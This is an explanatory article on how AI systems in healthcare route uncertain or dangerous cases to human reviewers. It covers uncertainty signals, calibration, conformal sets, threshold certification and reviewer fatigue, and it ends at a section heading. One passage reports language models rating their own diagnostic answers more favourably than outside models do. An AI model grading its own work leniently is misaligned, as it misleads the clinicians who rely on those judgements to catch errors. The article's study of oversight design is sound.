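# Routing, escalation and triage in AI-assisted healthcare: uncertain cases, safety-critical exceptions and reviewer fatigue

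## What it means to route, escalate and triage cases with AI

Triage means sorting patients by urgency so that clinicians see those who cannot wait first. Nurses do this when patients arrive at the emergency department. Software now sorts X-rays, blood results, patient messages and the diagnoses that other software proposes in a similar way. Routing is the broader term for deciding whether a case goes to automatic handling, one reviewer, several reviewers or emergency care. Escalation means handing a case to a human, or to a more senior or faster service, for a decision.

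Many of these systems send doubtful cases to a clinician as a precaution. This protects patients only as long as the clinician has the time and attention to review those cases well, and in a busy department both can run short without anyone noticing.

### One case from input to audit

Suppose a general practitioner sends a patient with a cough for a chest X-ray. The software receives the image along with the patient's age and the reason for the request. It should then check whether it can handle the image, because a model tested only on adults may misread a child's X-ray.

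The next step is a risk estimate. The model gives each finding it covers, such as fluid round the lung or an enlarged heart, a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. How far to trust that answer is a separate question. *CRC-Router* (2026), which describes a routing method for chest X-rays, defines the step formally. For an image x and a finding d, the model produces a score p_d(x) and predicts the finding when the score reaches a threshold t_d. A router then outputs an action a_d(x), which is either "accept" or "escalate". Escalated predictions go to a stronger model, another program or a human expert. Accepted predictions stand without review, so errors among them are the ones that matter for safety. The method tries to accept as many predictions as it can while keeping the risk within a target that the user sets.

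In addition to the uncertainty check, exception rules send dangerous cases to a human even when the model is certain. For example, a hospital might require that every suspected collapsed lung go to a radiologist at once. Either uncertainty or danger alone may be enough reason for a human to review a case.

An escalated X-ray joins a queue, and its place there determines how long the patient waits, however accurate the software is. A radiologist reads it and agrees with the software or overrules it. Someone then has to act on the result by writing the report, ringing the practice or admitting the patient. In a well-run service, someone later audits the process by rereading a sample of the X-rays that the software accepted, because mistakes among them may otherwise never be found.

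### Clearing, reordering and handing over

People use the word triage for three different jobs, and what can go wrong differs between them.

Clearing takes low-risk cases away from human readers. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) examines it in breast screening. Most of the team work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their "rule-out device" removes mammograms that look free of cancer from the radiologist's queue. Researchers often test such a device on old mammograms that radiologists have already read, and assume that the radiologists would have read the remaining ones the same way. Under that assumption, the device can remove cancers the radiologist found and false alarms the radiologist raised but can't add either, so the share of cancers found can only stay level or fall. In one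 US data set of 26,540 mammograms, a device that removed 19.3% of them would have lowered the share of cancers found from 90.6% to 90.1%, and raised the share of healthy patients correctly not recalled from 93.5% to 94.2%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much weight a missed cancer is given relative to a needless recall, and Fan and colleagues could not establish a significant improvement by either measure they tried.

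Reordering leaves every case with a human and changes only the sequence. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) explains that, without triage software, a radiologist reads images in order of arrival and stops for emergencies. With the software, the radiologist reads all the images it labels positive before the negative ones, and still stops for emergencies. The FDA created a device class for such software in 2018, after the company Viz.ai applied for its ContaCT product. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) states that such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue" and that the standard of care remains the default for every case. According to the eCFR's *Title 21*, the class was still in the federal code in July 2026.

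If the device misses a case here, the radiologist will still read the image, but later than the flagged ones. The FDA also lists a risk to other patients, because each positive notification may delay the reading of their images. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) examines the harder case of several devices prioritizing different diseases in one queue. A patient with an urgent condition that none of the devices is designed to detect then waits behind all of their flagged cases, including the false positives.

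Handing over means that the system decides the cases it can judge and passes the rest to someone else. *CRC-Router* does this, as does the diagnostic program in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026), which accepts the better-supported half of its own diagnoses and sends the other half to clinicians. On one benchmark, 98.9% of the accepted diagnoses were right. A clearing device sends anything that looks like disease to a human, but a system that hands over sorts cases by how uncertain they are, so it may accept a diagnosis of serious disease without human review if the evidence seems good enough.

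One service can combine routing, escalation and triage. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) proposes that future systems might accept a patient's online message automatically, under audit, when models agree that self-care is enough. Messages labelled urgent or emergency would go to a human even when the models agree, as would disagreements, invalid outputs and ambiguous cases. The proposal still needs a prospective trial, and the paper found none of its models fit to run alone.

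### Counting the errors

Four measures recur throughout this field. Sensitivity is the share of serious cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are in fact serious, and negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged cases that are in fact harmless. Take 10,000 cases of which 100 are serious, and a system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%:

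| | Serious | Harmless | Total | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 | PPV = 90 / 1,080 = 8.3% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 | NPV = 8,910 / 8,920 = 99.9% |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | |

Eleven flags in twelve are false, although the system is right about nine cases in ten, because it wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 patients who are not seriously ill (990) and correctly flags 90% of the 100 who are (90). Fan and colleagues give the general formula, PPV = ρ₊ / (ρ₊ + Q), where ρ₊ is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate and Q is the odds against disease, (1 − prevalence) / prevalence. In the table ρ₊ is 9 and Q is 99, so PPV is 9/108. In a clinic where 10% of patients are seriously ill, Q falls to 9 and the same software has a PPV of one half. To reach one half at a prevalence of 1%, with sensitivity still at 90%, specificity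 would have to rise to about 99.1%.

The system missed one in ten serious cases and still had an NPV of 99.9%, because almost all the cases were harmless. A program that flagged nothing would have an NPV of 99% here, and one that missed half of the serious cases at the same specificity would have 99.4%. An NPV therefore means little unless the sensitivity is reported with it. The true number of misses among cleared cases is also often unknown because, as Fan and colleagues note, screening services rarely re-examine the patients they do not recall.

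Under-triage is rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage is rating it as more urgent. According to *Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors*, under-triage overlooks patients who are rapidly getting worse, and over-triage wastes staff and equipment on people whose lives are not in danger. Studies use different denominators to calculate the two rates. *Assessing the appropriateness of helicopter emergency medical services for non-traumatic emergencies*, a Japanese study, calculates over-triage as the share of all dispatched flights that were unneeded, and under-triage as the share of patients taken only by road who should have flown. Applied to the table above, that method gives 92% over-triage and 0.1% under-triage. Calculating over-triage as a share of harmless cases and under-triage as a share of serious cases gives 10% for both.

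This matters when comparing software with people. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* found that human triage under-rated one-third of 5,929 patients with a brain haemorrhage, a torn aorta or a major heart attack. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* reports only 8.5% under-triage and 57.1% over-triage, but across all 74,564 behavioural health visits it could classify. For AI tools in primary care, the systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* gives under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. It adds that the lowest under-triage rate may come from a stricter definition, limited to harm. These rates can't be used to rank software against nurses, because they cover different groups of patients and may define under-triage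 differently.

### Why designs lean towards human review, and its limits

Each of the 990 false flags in the table takes a clinician a few minutes to review, while each of the 10 misses may lead to a death, so a designer who is unsure will add flags. Institutions also encourage this. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), a white paper on British hospital medicine, reports that NHS England, regulators and the World Health Organization endorse software that supports clinicians over software that replaces them.

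They also warn that a company can comply with little effort by placing a clinician at the end of the chain as a final checkpoint. The clinician then becomes a "liability sink", a person who absorbs the blame for upstream decisions beyond their control. Requiring the clinician's sign-off can shift responsibility without making anyone safer. The clinicians and the actors playing patients in the study all expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened.

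Even genuine human review involves delay, because a case that needs a person has to wait for one, and being placed further back in the queue has consequences. In the emergency-department study of high-risk conditions, some patients with brain haemorrhage had their urgency under-rated. Among those who received blood-pressure medication, the order came 33.3 minutes later than for other patients, after adjustment. Their scan orders came only 2.4 minutes later, which may not matter clinically, and the study found no significant delay for heart attacks. The consequences of a wait evidently depend on the disease and on what else the hospital has in place.

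The other limit is reviewer capacity. If each review takes five minutes, the 1,080 flags in the table need 90 hours of clinical time, or one hour for each serious case found. Suppose the designers lower the threshold, so that sensitivity rises to 95% and specificity falls to 80%. The system then flags 2,075 cases, and finding the five extra serious ones takes about 83 more hours, or nearly 17 hours each. This calculation treats reviewers as recognising every serious case they see. If the heavier load tires them, the department can find fewer serious cases with the more sensitive system. For example, with invented recognition rates of 95% at the lighter load and 85% at the heavier one, it would find about 86 serious cases before the change and 81 after it.

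*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) makes the same point about systems that pass many false positives straight to people, and recommends adding layers of software before human review. Cheap models would sort cases, mid-range models would screen them, and the strongest models would settle the ambiguous or risky ones, leaving human reviewers with those that remain unresolved or high-stakes. This would shorten the queue, but each added layer could also wrongly filter out a dangerous case before a person sees it, so the benefit depends on how often the middle layers are wrong. Adding software also doesn't necessarily relieve reviewers. Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, cite evidence that frequent use of AI may raise radiologists' risk of burnout, particularly under a high workload.

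### The older precedent: clinical laboratories

Hospital laboratories faced this problem well before the current wave of AI. A large laboratory produces far more results than its specialists can read, and most are unremarkable. Laboratories responded with autoverification, in which software releases a result without human review if it passes a set of written rules. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* describes a system that Zhongshan Hospital in China designed in 2012. It had 359 rules for 60 tests, and a report had to satisfy all of them.

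*National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard rules for Croatian laboratories. The software holds a result if the patient's age or sex is missing, if the analyser reported a fault, or if the sample was spoiled. Three further rules concern the measured value itself.

The range rule holds any value outside limits that the laboratory chooses, often from its own past results. In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) set the limits for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) at 0.151 and 8.456 μIU/mL, which enclose 99% of their hospital's results.

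The delta check compares a result with the same patient's previous one. A large jump may mean that the patient has changed, or that somebody labelled the tube with the wrong name. The usual limit is the reference change value,

RCV = Z × √2 × √(CVₐ² + CVᵢ²),

where CVₐ is the percentage variation of the measuring process, CVᵢ is the normal variation within one person, and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With the 7.1% and 21.2% that Gao and colleagues use for TSH, the limit comes to about 62%. A rise from 2.0 to 3.0 within their 60-day window passes, and a rise from 2.0 to 3.5 waits for a human.

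The laboratory's exception rule covers critical values, which are results so far from normal that the patient's life is in danger unless someone acts promptly. *Critical insights* credits George Lundberg with introducing the concept in 1972. Rimac and colleagues say that software should never release a critical value. Instead, a specialist should validate it by hand, and the laboratory should report it to the clinician immediately. In the clotting laboratory described in *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, a prothrombin time (a measure of how fast blood clots) of 70 seconds or more goes to a specialist, who checks it and repeats the test before the immediate phone call to the clinician. Even an accurate result goes to a person if it signals this level of danger to the patient.

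*Analysis of laboratory critical values at a referral Spanish tertiary university hospital* notes that there is no consensus on the limits that define a critical laboratory value, or even on which tests should have such limits. At Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok, pathologists and clinicians agree on the limits among themselves every one to two years, according to *The effect of laboratory critical value reporting on patient management*.

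The evidence is stronger on speed than on safety. After some adjustment, Gao and colleagues' system released 77.8% of thyroid specimens automatically, and the median turnaround fell from 122.1 to 88.6 minutes. Range violations caused 70% of the holds and delta checks 26%. In a trial run, senior technologists re-examined 151 of the 4,540 specimens that the software had passed and found no errors. This is somewhat reassuring, but finding no errors in 151 specimens is still compatible with an error rate of about 2%, or about 90 of the 4,540. Two of the authors work for Siemens, which supplied the analysers and the middleware.

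Çinpolat (2026) reports in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* that software at a Turkish university hospital released 71% of individual results but only 21% of complete tubes. Each tube is used for many tests, and a specialist is still needed if even one result is held. When a healthy person has 20 tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one result falls outside its reference range. An imaging system that accepts or escalates each finding separately has the same problem, so its acceptance rate per finding will overstate how much reading it saves. Median turnaround at the hospital fell by 6 minutes for emergency tests and 12 minutes for routine ones. Çinpolat did not compare automatic and manual decisions on the same samples, so the rate of wrongly released results is unknown.

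Machine learning is now entering this older system. *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* (Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol, 2026) compared a Thai hospital's written rules with trained models on 12,641 blood counts, of which almost a third needed human review. The rules caught 89% of the counts that needed review and released only 46% of the rest. The best model, at a setting meant to catch 95%, released 81% of the rest. Needless reviews fell from about 4,800 to 1,600, and misses fell from about 430 to 190. The study covers a single hospital, and the model used no delta checks. Its most influential inputs were warning flags that the analyser already produced, so much of the gain seems to come from weighing those flags together, whereas the written rules stop a result if any one flag appears.

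## How a system measures its own uncertainty

A router needs a numerical measure of uncertainty to identify doubtful cases. A laboratory can calculate one from the known variation of its analyser, but a diagnostic model's uncertainty has to be estimated from its output alone. The methods for doing this differ in the resources they require and the errors they miss.

*The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine* (Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) separates epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the illness itself, such as whether a cancer will spread. Another scan or a better model can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Most of the signals below combine the two into one score, so a hospital can't tell from a low score whether to order another test or call a doctor.

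### Classifier probability and calibration

An image classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each disease, and a standard function converts the logits into numbers between 0 and 1. Using these numbers to measure uncertainty takes no extra computation, because the classifier already calculates them. They are often too high, because training keeps pushing the score of a right answer towards 1 even after it reaches 0.95. When the numbers must add up to 1, the whole total goes to diseases the model was trained on, even if the image shows a different one, so unfamiliar images need a separate check.

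A model is well calibrated if about 80% of its answers are right among the cases to which it gives 80% confidence. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N cases into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence, conf(b), with the share of right answers in it, acc(b):

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b. Suppose 600 of 1,000 cases have an average confidence of 95% and 90% of them are right, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 70% and 50% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. A small group can go badly wrong without moving this figure much. Twenty cases at 99% confidence, half of them wrong, would add only about one point.

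Temperature scaling, a common correction for miscalibration, divides every logit by one constant, which developers fit on cases with known answers. For a yes-or-no finding, this changes the confidence values but not the order of the cases, so a hospital that accepts the most confident half will still accept the same cases. Good calibration does not ensure that a model can separate the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. A model that is right in 84% of cases and assigns 84% confidence to every one has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence scores are useless for deciding which patients need a doctor.

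Calibration also depends on how common the illness is, as predictive value does, so a probability that is correct in a clinic where few patients are ill will be too low in one where many are. The type of case may matter too, and a single average could hide a specialty in which a model's confidence is uninformative. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) therefore tested uncertainty estimates for ten open models separately across eleven clinical specialties and six types of question.

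A risk-coverage curve shows how well a system's confidence signal separates its correct answers from its errors. Evaluators rank the cases by confidence, accept them from the top, and plot the error rate among accepted cases (the risk) against the share accepted (the coverage). If the signal is useful, the risk stays near zero until coverage is high, whereas a useless signal leaves it at the model's overall error rate throughout.

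Qiu, Sun and colleagues provide the data for such a curve in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, a study from November 2026. They worked with a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, that a hospital can run on its own computers. It questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and submitted a diagnosis in 551 acute cases, which the researchers rebuilt from the records of a Boston hospital. It was right in 84.03% of them. Four signals then ranked the same kind of output:

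| Signal | Consultations per patient | Correct among the accepted half | Largest share accepted at 98% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1 | 89.82% | 0% |
| Stated probability | 1 | Depends on how ties are broken | 39.56% to 60.44% |
| Agreement across five runs | 5 | 98.91% | 61.34% |
| Evidence sufficiency | 1 | 98.91% | 59.53% |

### Token probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. Qiu and colleagues scored the submitted diagnosis by the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. If the three tokens of a diagnosis have probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95, the score is the cube root of their product, about 0.80. Computing the score needs no further calls to the model, but the medical education platform Omnicuris (2026) notes that commercial models often don't provide token probabilities.

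The score's weakness is that it depends on wording. "Acute cholecystitis" and "inflamed gallbladder" can describe the same patient and have quite different token probabilities. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) object in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that next-word probability is not pre-test probability, the chance that a patient has a disease before the test result comes in. On the 551 cases, the half with the highest token probability contained 28 wrong diagnoses, compared with three in the half with the best evidence scores.

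The signal does even worse at finding a single unsupported statement in a longer text. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) tested token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The test used hospital discharge summaries in which experts had marked every statement that the patient's record did not support. For two medical models, token entropy had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.43 to 0.54. AUROC here is the probability that an unsupported token scores as more uncertain than a supported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

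Their own method runs the finished summary through the model twice, with and without the patient's record. A word that becomes more probable with the record probably has support there, while one that is just as probable without it may only fit the surrounding text. A classifier trained on these differences, among many other features, scored 0.88 to 0.94. It takes little computation but needs expert annotations to train on, and the two data sets held only 100 summaries each. In the machine-written summaries, where about 2% of the text lacked support, its average precision across thresholds was between 0.23 and 0.29, so a reviewer would still have to read many false flags.

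### Stated confidence and abstention

An even simpler method is to ask the model for a number. When Qiu and colleagues asked for a probability between 0 and 1, more than 60% of the answers were either 1.0 or 0.95. A threshold meant to accept half of the cases then falls among identical scores, so an arbitrary rule has to determine which of the tied patients see a doctor. This is why the third column of the table has no single figure for this signal.

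Abstention is a cruder form of self-report, and the strongest models may hardly use it. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten physicians and nine language models marked answers to 3,800 German examination questions, with five answers to each question. Raters could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it. On the 200 questions that every physician rated, Gemini 3 Flash came closest of the models to the physicians' consensus. Its kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.694, against 0.709 for a typical physician compared with the other nine. GPT-5.4 Mini came next at 0.616, and neither model abstained once in 19,000 judgements.

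The physicians abstained more as the questions became harder, with their median rate rising from 2.68% on the easiest group of questions to 13.74% on the hardest. But a model that abstains more often is not necessarily better. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B abstained the most of any model, at 6.41% and 4.23%, and agreed least with the physicians. Qwen3-4B even abstained slightly less on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

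Every rater had a reference answer, which gives a strong model less reason to abstain, but the physicians had it too and still abstained. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and marking examination answers is quite different from diagnosing patients. Even so, giving a capable model the option to abstain is evidently not enough to make it hand over hard cases, so a hospital would need a rule outside the model that forces the handover.

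### Agreement across repeated runs

A language model normally picks its words with some randomness, so the same case can produce different diagnoses on different runs. If five runs give five different diagnoses, a doctor should review the case. The program first has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Qiu and colleagues converted each diagnosis into a vector representing its meaning and averaged the similarity between all pairs. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread across the groups.

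This signal sorted the 551 cases very well, but it needs five complete consultations. One took about four minutes on the study's hardware, so five in a row would take about 20. A system that already samples several answers to take a majority vote needs no extra consultations. In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) point out that such a vote discards the disagreement between answers, which they found informative in a pre-registered test of seven open-weight models. They also found that disagreement reveals arbitrary errors but misses confident, reproducible ones, and they advise using it as a filter for triage, never to certify that an answer is right.

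Comparing repeated runs can miss an error that the model makes consistently. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong diagnosis with probability q on each run. Five independent runs all give that diagnosis with probability q⁵. For q = 0.3 this is about 0.2%, so the error nearly always shows up as disagreement. For q = 0.99 it is 95%, and for q = 1 it is 100%. More runs give a better estimate of how often the model produces each answer, but they don't measure whether the answer is correct. A model that learned a wrong association, or that lacks the scan on which the diagnosis depends, can therefore give the same wrong diagnosis on every run.

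Confidence scores based on agreement between repeated answers can also be too high. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) calculated confidence from repeated samples and found overconfidence in every leading model it tested, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The smaller models were more overconfident. These models are now old, but a newer model that makes fewer errors can still repeat the same wrong answer across samples and so receive a high confidence score.

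Comparing different models can help reveal a mistake, since a second model may not share it. SCOUT, a system from China's National Center for Cardiovascular Diseases, does this for coronary heart disease. According to the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Scalable Clinical Oversight of Large Language Models Via Uncertainty Triangulation (SCOUT)*, the system combines disagreement between models, inconsistency within one model and a critique of the model's reasoning, and sends unreliable predictions to clinicians. In the randomised crossover trial, clinicians work both with SCOUT and with standard manual review. The trial aims to show that accuracy with SCOUT is not unacceptably worse.

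A team from Fuwai Hospital in Beijing presented the trial at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in August 2026. Their talk, *Clinicians need to review only half of LLM outputs* (2026), claims that reviewing half preserves diagnostic accuracy. A randomised comparison with working clinicians is a stronger design than a replay of old cases. But Tundra Space's copy of the registration, *Scalable Clinical Oversight of Large Language Models Via Uncertainty Triangulation*, lists a planned enrolment of seven, presumably the clinicians reading the cases. Results from so few people may not hold for other clinicians, and a conference talk is early evidence. The three signals are also not independent in practice, because models that learned from similar texts can share an error, and none of them will have a scan that nobody ordered.

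### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single diagnosis with a set of diagnoses large enough to contain the true one at a chosen rate. The developers start with n cases whose diagnoses they know. For each case, they calculate a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave the true diagnosis. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off, where α is the error rate they will tolerate. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

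With 99 known cases and α at 10%, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model assigns a patient a probability of 0.92 for appendicitis, the set contains only that diagnosis. If it assigns 0.45 to an inflamed gallbladder, 0.35 to biliary colic and 0.17 to pancreatitis, the set contains all three, and a router would send the patient to a clinician. This takes very little computation. If new patients resemble the known ones, the set contains the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the sets will be larger.

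This guarantee is of limited use for routing because it covers only the average over all patients. The sets could miss a rare disease in every patient who has it and still meet the target. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the cases the system accepts. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients get a set with one diagnosis, and the system accepts those diagnoses. The method allows 100 misses in total, and if all of them fell among the accepted patients, 20% of the accepted diagnoses would be wrong. A hospital therefore has to measure the error rate among accepted patients directly. The guarantee also no longer holds if the patient population changes, for example when the system moves to another hospital.

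### Scoring the evidence without the diagnosis

The methods so far measure doubt about an answer, while Qiu and colleagues test whether the evidence is good enough to support any diagnosis. When the model is ready to submit, the program removes the proposed diagnosis and the reasoning behind it, leaving the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and imaging. The same model then rates this material on five levels, from "Not sufficient at all" to "Fully sufficient". The masking is meant to stop a plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis from raising the score.

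The model writes no text at this step. The program reads the logit ℓᵢ that the model gives to each of the five options. Models tend to favour some options whatever the input, so the researchers measured this bias with three inputs that carry no information: an empty text, "N/A" and a blank placeholder. They averaged the resulting logits to get a baseline ℓᵢ⁰ for each option and subtracted it:

p̃ᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ − ℓᵢ⁰) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ − ℓⱼ⁰)

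The final score is S = Σ wᵢ p̃ᵢ, with weights wᵢ of 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. For example, corrected probabilities of 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.50 give a score of 0.825. Because the score averages over the whole scale, all 551 cases had different scores, which eliminated ties. The reading adds less than 0.3% to consultation time.

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025) asked commercial models a similar question, but gave them the correct diagnosis and its diagnostic criteria. This tests whether a model can recognise limited evidence when it already has the correct diagnosis, which a system in use would not have.

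When the diagnosis is masked, the evidence score can't show that the model has misread good evidence. One patient in a second set of cases had gallstones with an inflamed gallbladder. All five runs obtained the same ultrasound findings, but the first run diagnosed biliary colic, while the other four were right. The evidence in the first run scored 0.853, high enough for automatic acceptance, and only the repeated runs exposed the error.

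### Certifying a threshold with the Wilson bound

No signal worked in every setting, so Qiu and colleagues make the use of any signal conditional on a test with local cases. The hospital decides in advance what share of cases it wants to accept, here half, and what share of those must be right, here 95%. It scores a calibration set of patients with known diagnoses and sets the threshold at the score that divides the set in half. The program then compares each new patient's score with this threshold. When the researchers searched the calibration set for the threshold that would accept the most cases, instead of choosing the share in advance, the system met its target much less often on new cases.

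An observed 95% is not enough for approval, because a small sample can flatter the system. The test uses a lower limit on the true rate, the one-sided Wilson bound. If p̂ is the share correct among m accepted cases, the bound is

[p̂ + z²/2m − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/m + z²/4m²)] / (1 + z²/m)

with z = 1.645 for 95% confidence. Take 273 correct out of 276, the result for the accepted half of the 551 cases. The observed share is 98.9% and the bound is about 97.3%, comfortably above 95%. With fewer cases the test becomes severe. A sample of 52 passes only if it contains no error at all, and a single error among 60 lowers the bound to 92.9%.

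The outcome decides which of three tiers the hospital uses. If the evidence score passes after a single run per patient, the hospital uses that score. If it fails, the hospital tests agreement across five runs, if there is time to run them. If that fails too, every case goes to a clinician. Testing two methods on the same patients gives a bad system two chances to pass, so the risk of a wrong approval could in theory reach 10% instead of 5%.

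To test the procedure, the researchers randomly divided each data set into calibration and test cases 200 times. On the 551 acute cases, the single run passed in 98% of the divisions. The second data set covered 599 patients with appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, diverticulitis or pancreatitis, which have overlapping symptoms. The accepted half of these cases was 96.67% correct, above the target, but the single run passed in only 17.5% of the divisions. It usually failed because the formula allows at most three errors among the 150 accepted cases in each calibration set, and an accuracy of 96.67% corresponds to five.

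Five runs raised the accepted half of this second set to 99.00% correct, and the procedure as a whole met its target on the test cases in 96% of the divisions. In 3.5% of the divisions, it approved a system that then missed the target. With a stricter target of 98%, the procedure sent every case to clinicians in 85.5% of the divisions for the first set and 88.5% for the second, because it then allowed no errors among 150 accepted cases.

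### Where automatic acceptance failed

On 274 cases from nine groups of specialties, only 55.47% of the accepted half were right. Larger models raised this to 81.02% and 86.13%, still below a relaxed target of 90%. Running the small model five times didn't help much, with 63.11% of the accepted half right on the 225 cases with complete runs. The model was wrong all five times in 31 of these cases. In 23 of the 31, it gave five different wrong answers, which a consensus rule might catch. For one patient with tuberculosis of the central nervous system, three runs obtained a positive tuberculosis test from the spinal fluid but still diagnosed three other diseases.

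Missing imaging caused a different failure. The researchers tested the model on the records of 181 liver cancer patients from their own hospital, 156 with the common type (hepatocellular carcinoma) and 25 with a rarer cancer of the bile ducts inside the liver. With the full records, the model was right for 98.90% of the accepted half. This is less impressive than it looks, because every accepted patient had the common type, and over the whole group the model did no better than a keyword search of the radiologists' reports. Accuracy in the accepted half fell to 94.51% without the radiologists' conclusions and to 84.62% without any imaging, which is lower than the 86.2% that a program would score by naming the common cancer for every patient in the group. Several of the accepted errors recurred across the repeated runs, as expected when every run lacks the same information.

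Atypical tumours had a similar effect. In an enlarged group of 514 patients, with many more bile-duct cancers, accuracy in the accepted half was 88.33% even with complete records. The test correctly sent all the cross-specialty cases to clinicians, and did the same for the liver records without conclusions or imaging in at least 98.5% of the divisions. But it can detect a problem only if the calibration cases contain it. Bile-duct cancers normally make up 10% to 15% of primary liver cancers, and accuracy approached or fell below the target once their share reached 20%. If the mix of patients shifts after approval, the system will keep accepting cases at the fixed threshold until someone rechecks the errors.

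The study is retrospective, using simulated patients in the three benchmark sets and old records in the liver group. The researchers registered it on 12 November 2026, after they had completed the main analyses. The same small model played the patient, made the diagnosis, scored the evidence and judged whether the diagnosis was correct. It may have judged its own diagnoses too favourably, because Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points higher than outside models did. A larger model agreed with 99.46% of the judgements on the 551 cases, but with only 86% to 90% on the cross-specialty set. Pathology supported the liver diagnoses.

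Che Sun, one of the two lead authors, ran the model experiments and the statistics. Sun works for Shenzhen Mindray Bio-Medical Electronics, which makes medical equipment. According to the paper, the company did not fund the study or have any role in it.

Qiu and colleagues report a reduction in computing of about 80% compared with five runs, but this doesn't account for clinicians' time. Of the 551 cases, the half that went to review contained 85 of the model's 88 errors, along with 190 correct diagnoses that a clinician would also have had to check.

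## Where to set the threshold for human review

Qiu and colleagues decided in advance to accept half of the cases and set their threshold accordingly. This makes the workload predictable, but the threshold doesn't reflect how much harm a wrong diagnosis does. A hospital can instead calculate the threshold from the burden of a review and the harm of a missed illness.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

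Suppose software is about to clear a patient who has a probability p of a serious condition. Let C be the cost of missing the condition, r the cost of a clinician's review, and s the reviewer's sensitivity. Without a review, the expected loss is p × C. With one, the hospital always pays r, and it still loses C if the patient is ill and the reviewer fails to notice, so the expected loss is r + p × (1 − s) × C. Reviewing is the cheaper choice when

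p × s × C > r, which is the same as p > r / (s × C).

If missing a serious case is 1,000 times as bad as doing a review, and the reviewer recognises 90% of serious cases, the threshold for review is a risk of 1/900, or about 0.11%. If the reviewer recognises only 60%, the threshold rises to 1/600, or about 0.17%, because each review catches fewer serious cases. A patient with a 0.14% risk of serious illness would therefore be reviewed with the first reviewer but not with the second.

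Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly recall 5% of healthy patients and each recall costs 20 times as much as a review, false alarms nearly double the average cost of a review. The threshold for the better reviewer then doubles to about 0.22%.

The rule can mislead because it treats each patient separately. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the more sensitive setting added 995 reviews and flagged five additional serious cases. The risk per added review was 0.5%, well above 0.11%, so the change was justified under the rule. Yet the department found fewer serious cases overall, because the heavier load tired its reviewers. Because each review also affects the other patients in the queue, some deferral methods account for the reviewer's tiredness as well.

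A threshold this low is also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that patients just below it have a risk under 0.11%, a hospital would need to follow about 2,700 such patients and find no serious cases.

### Chow's reject rule

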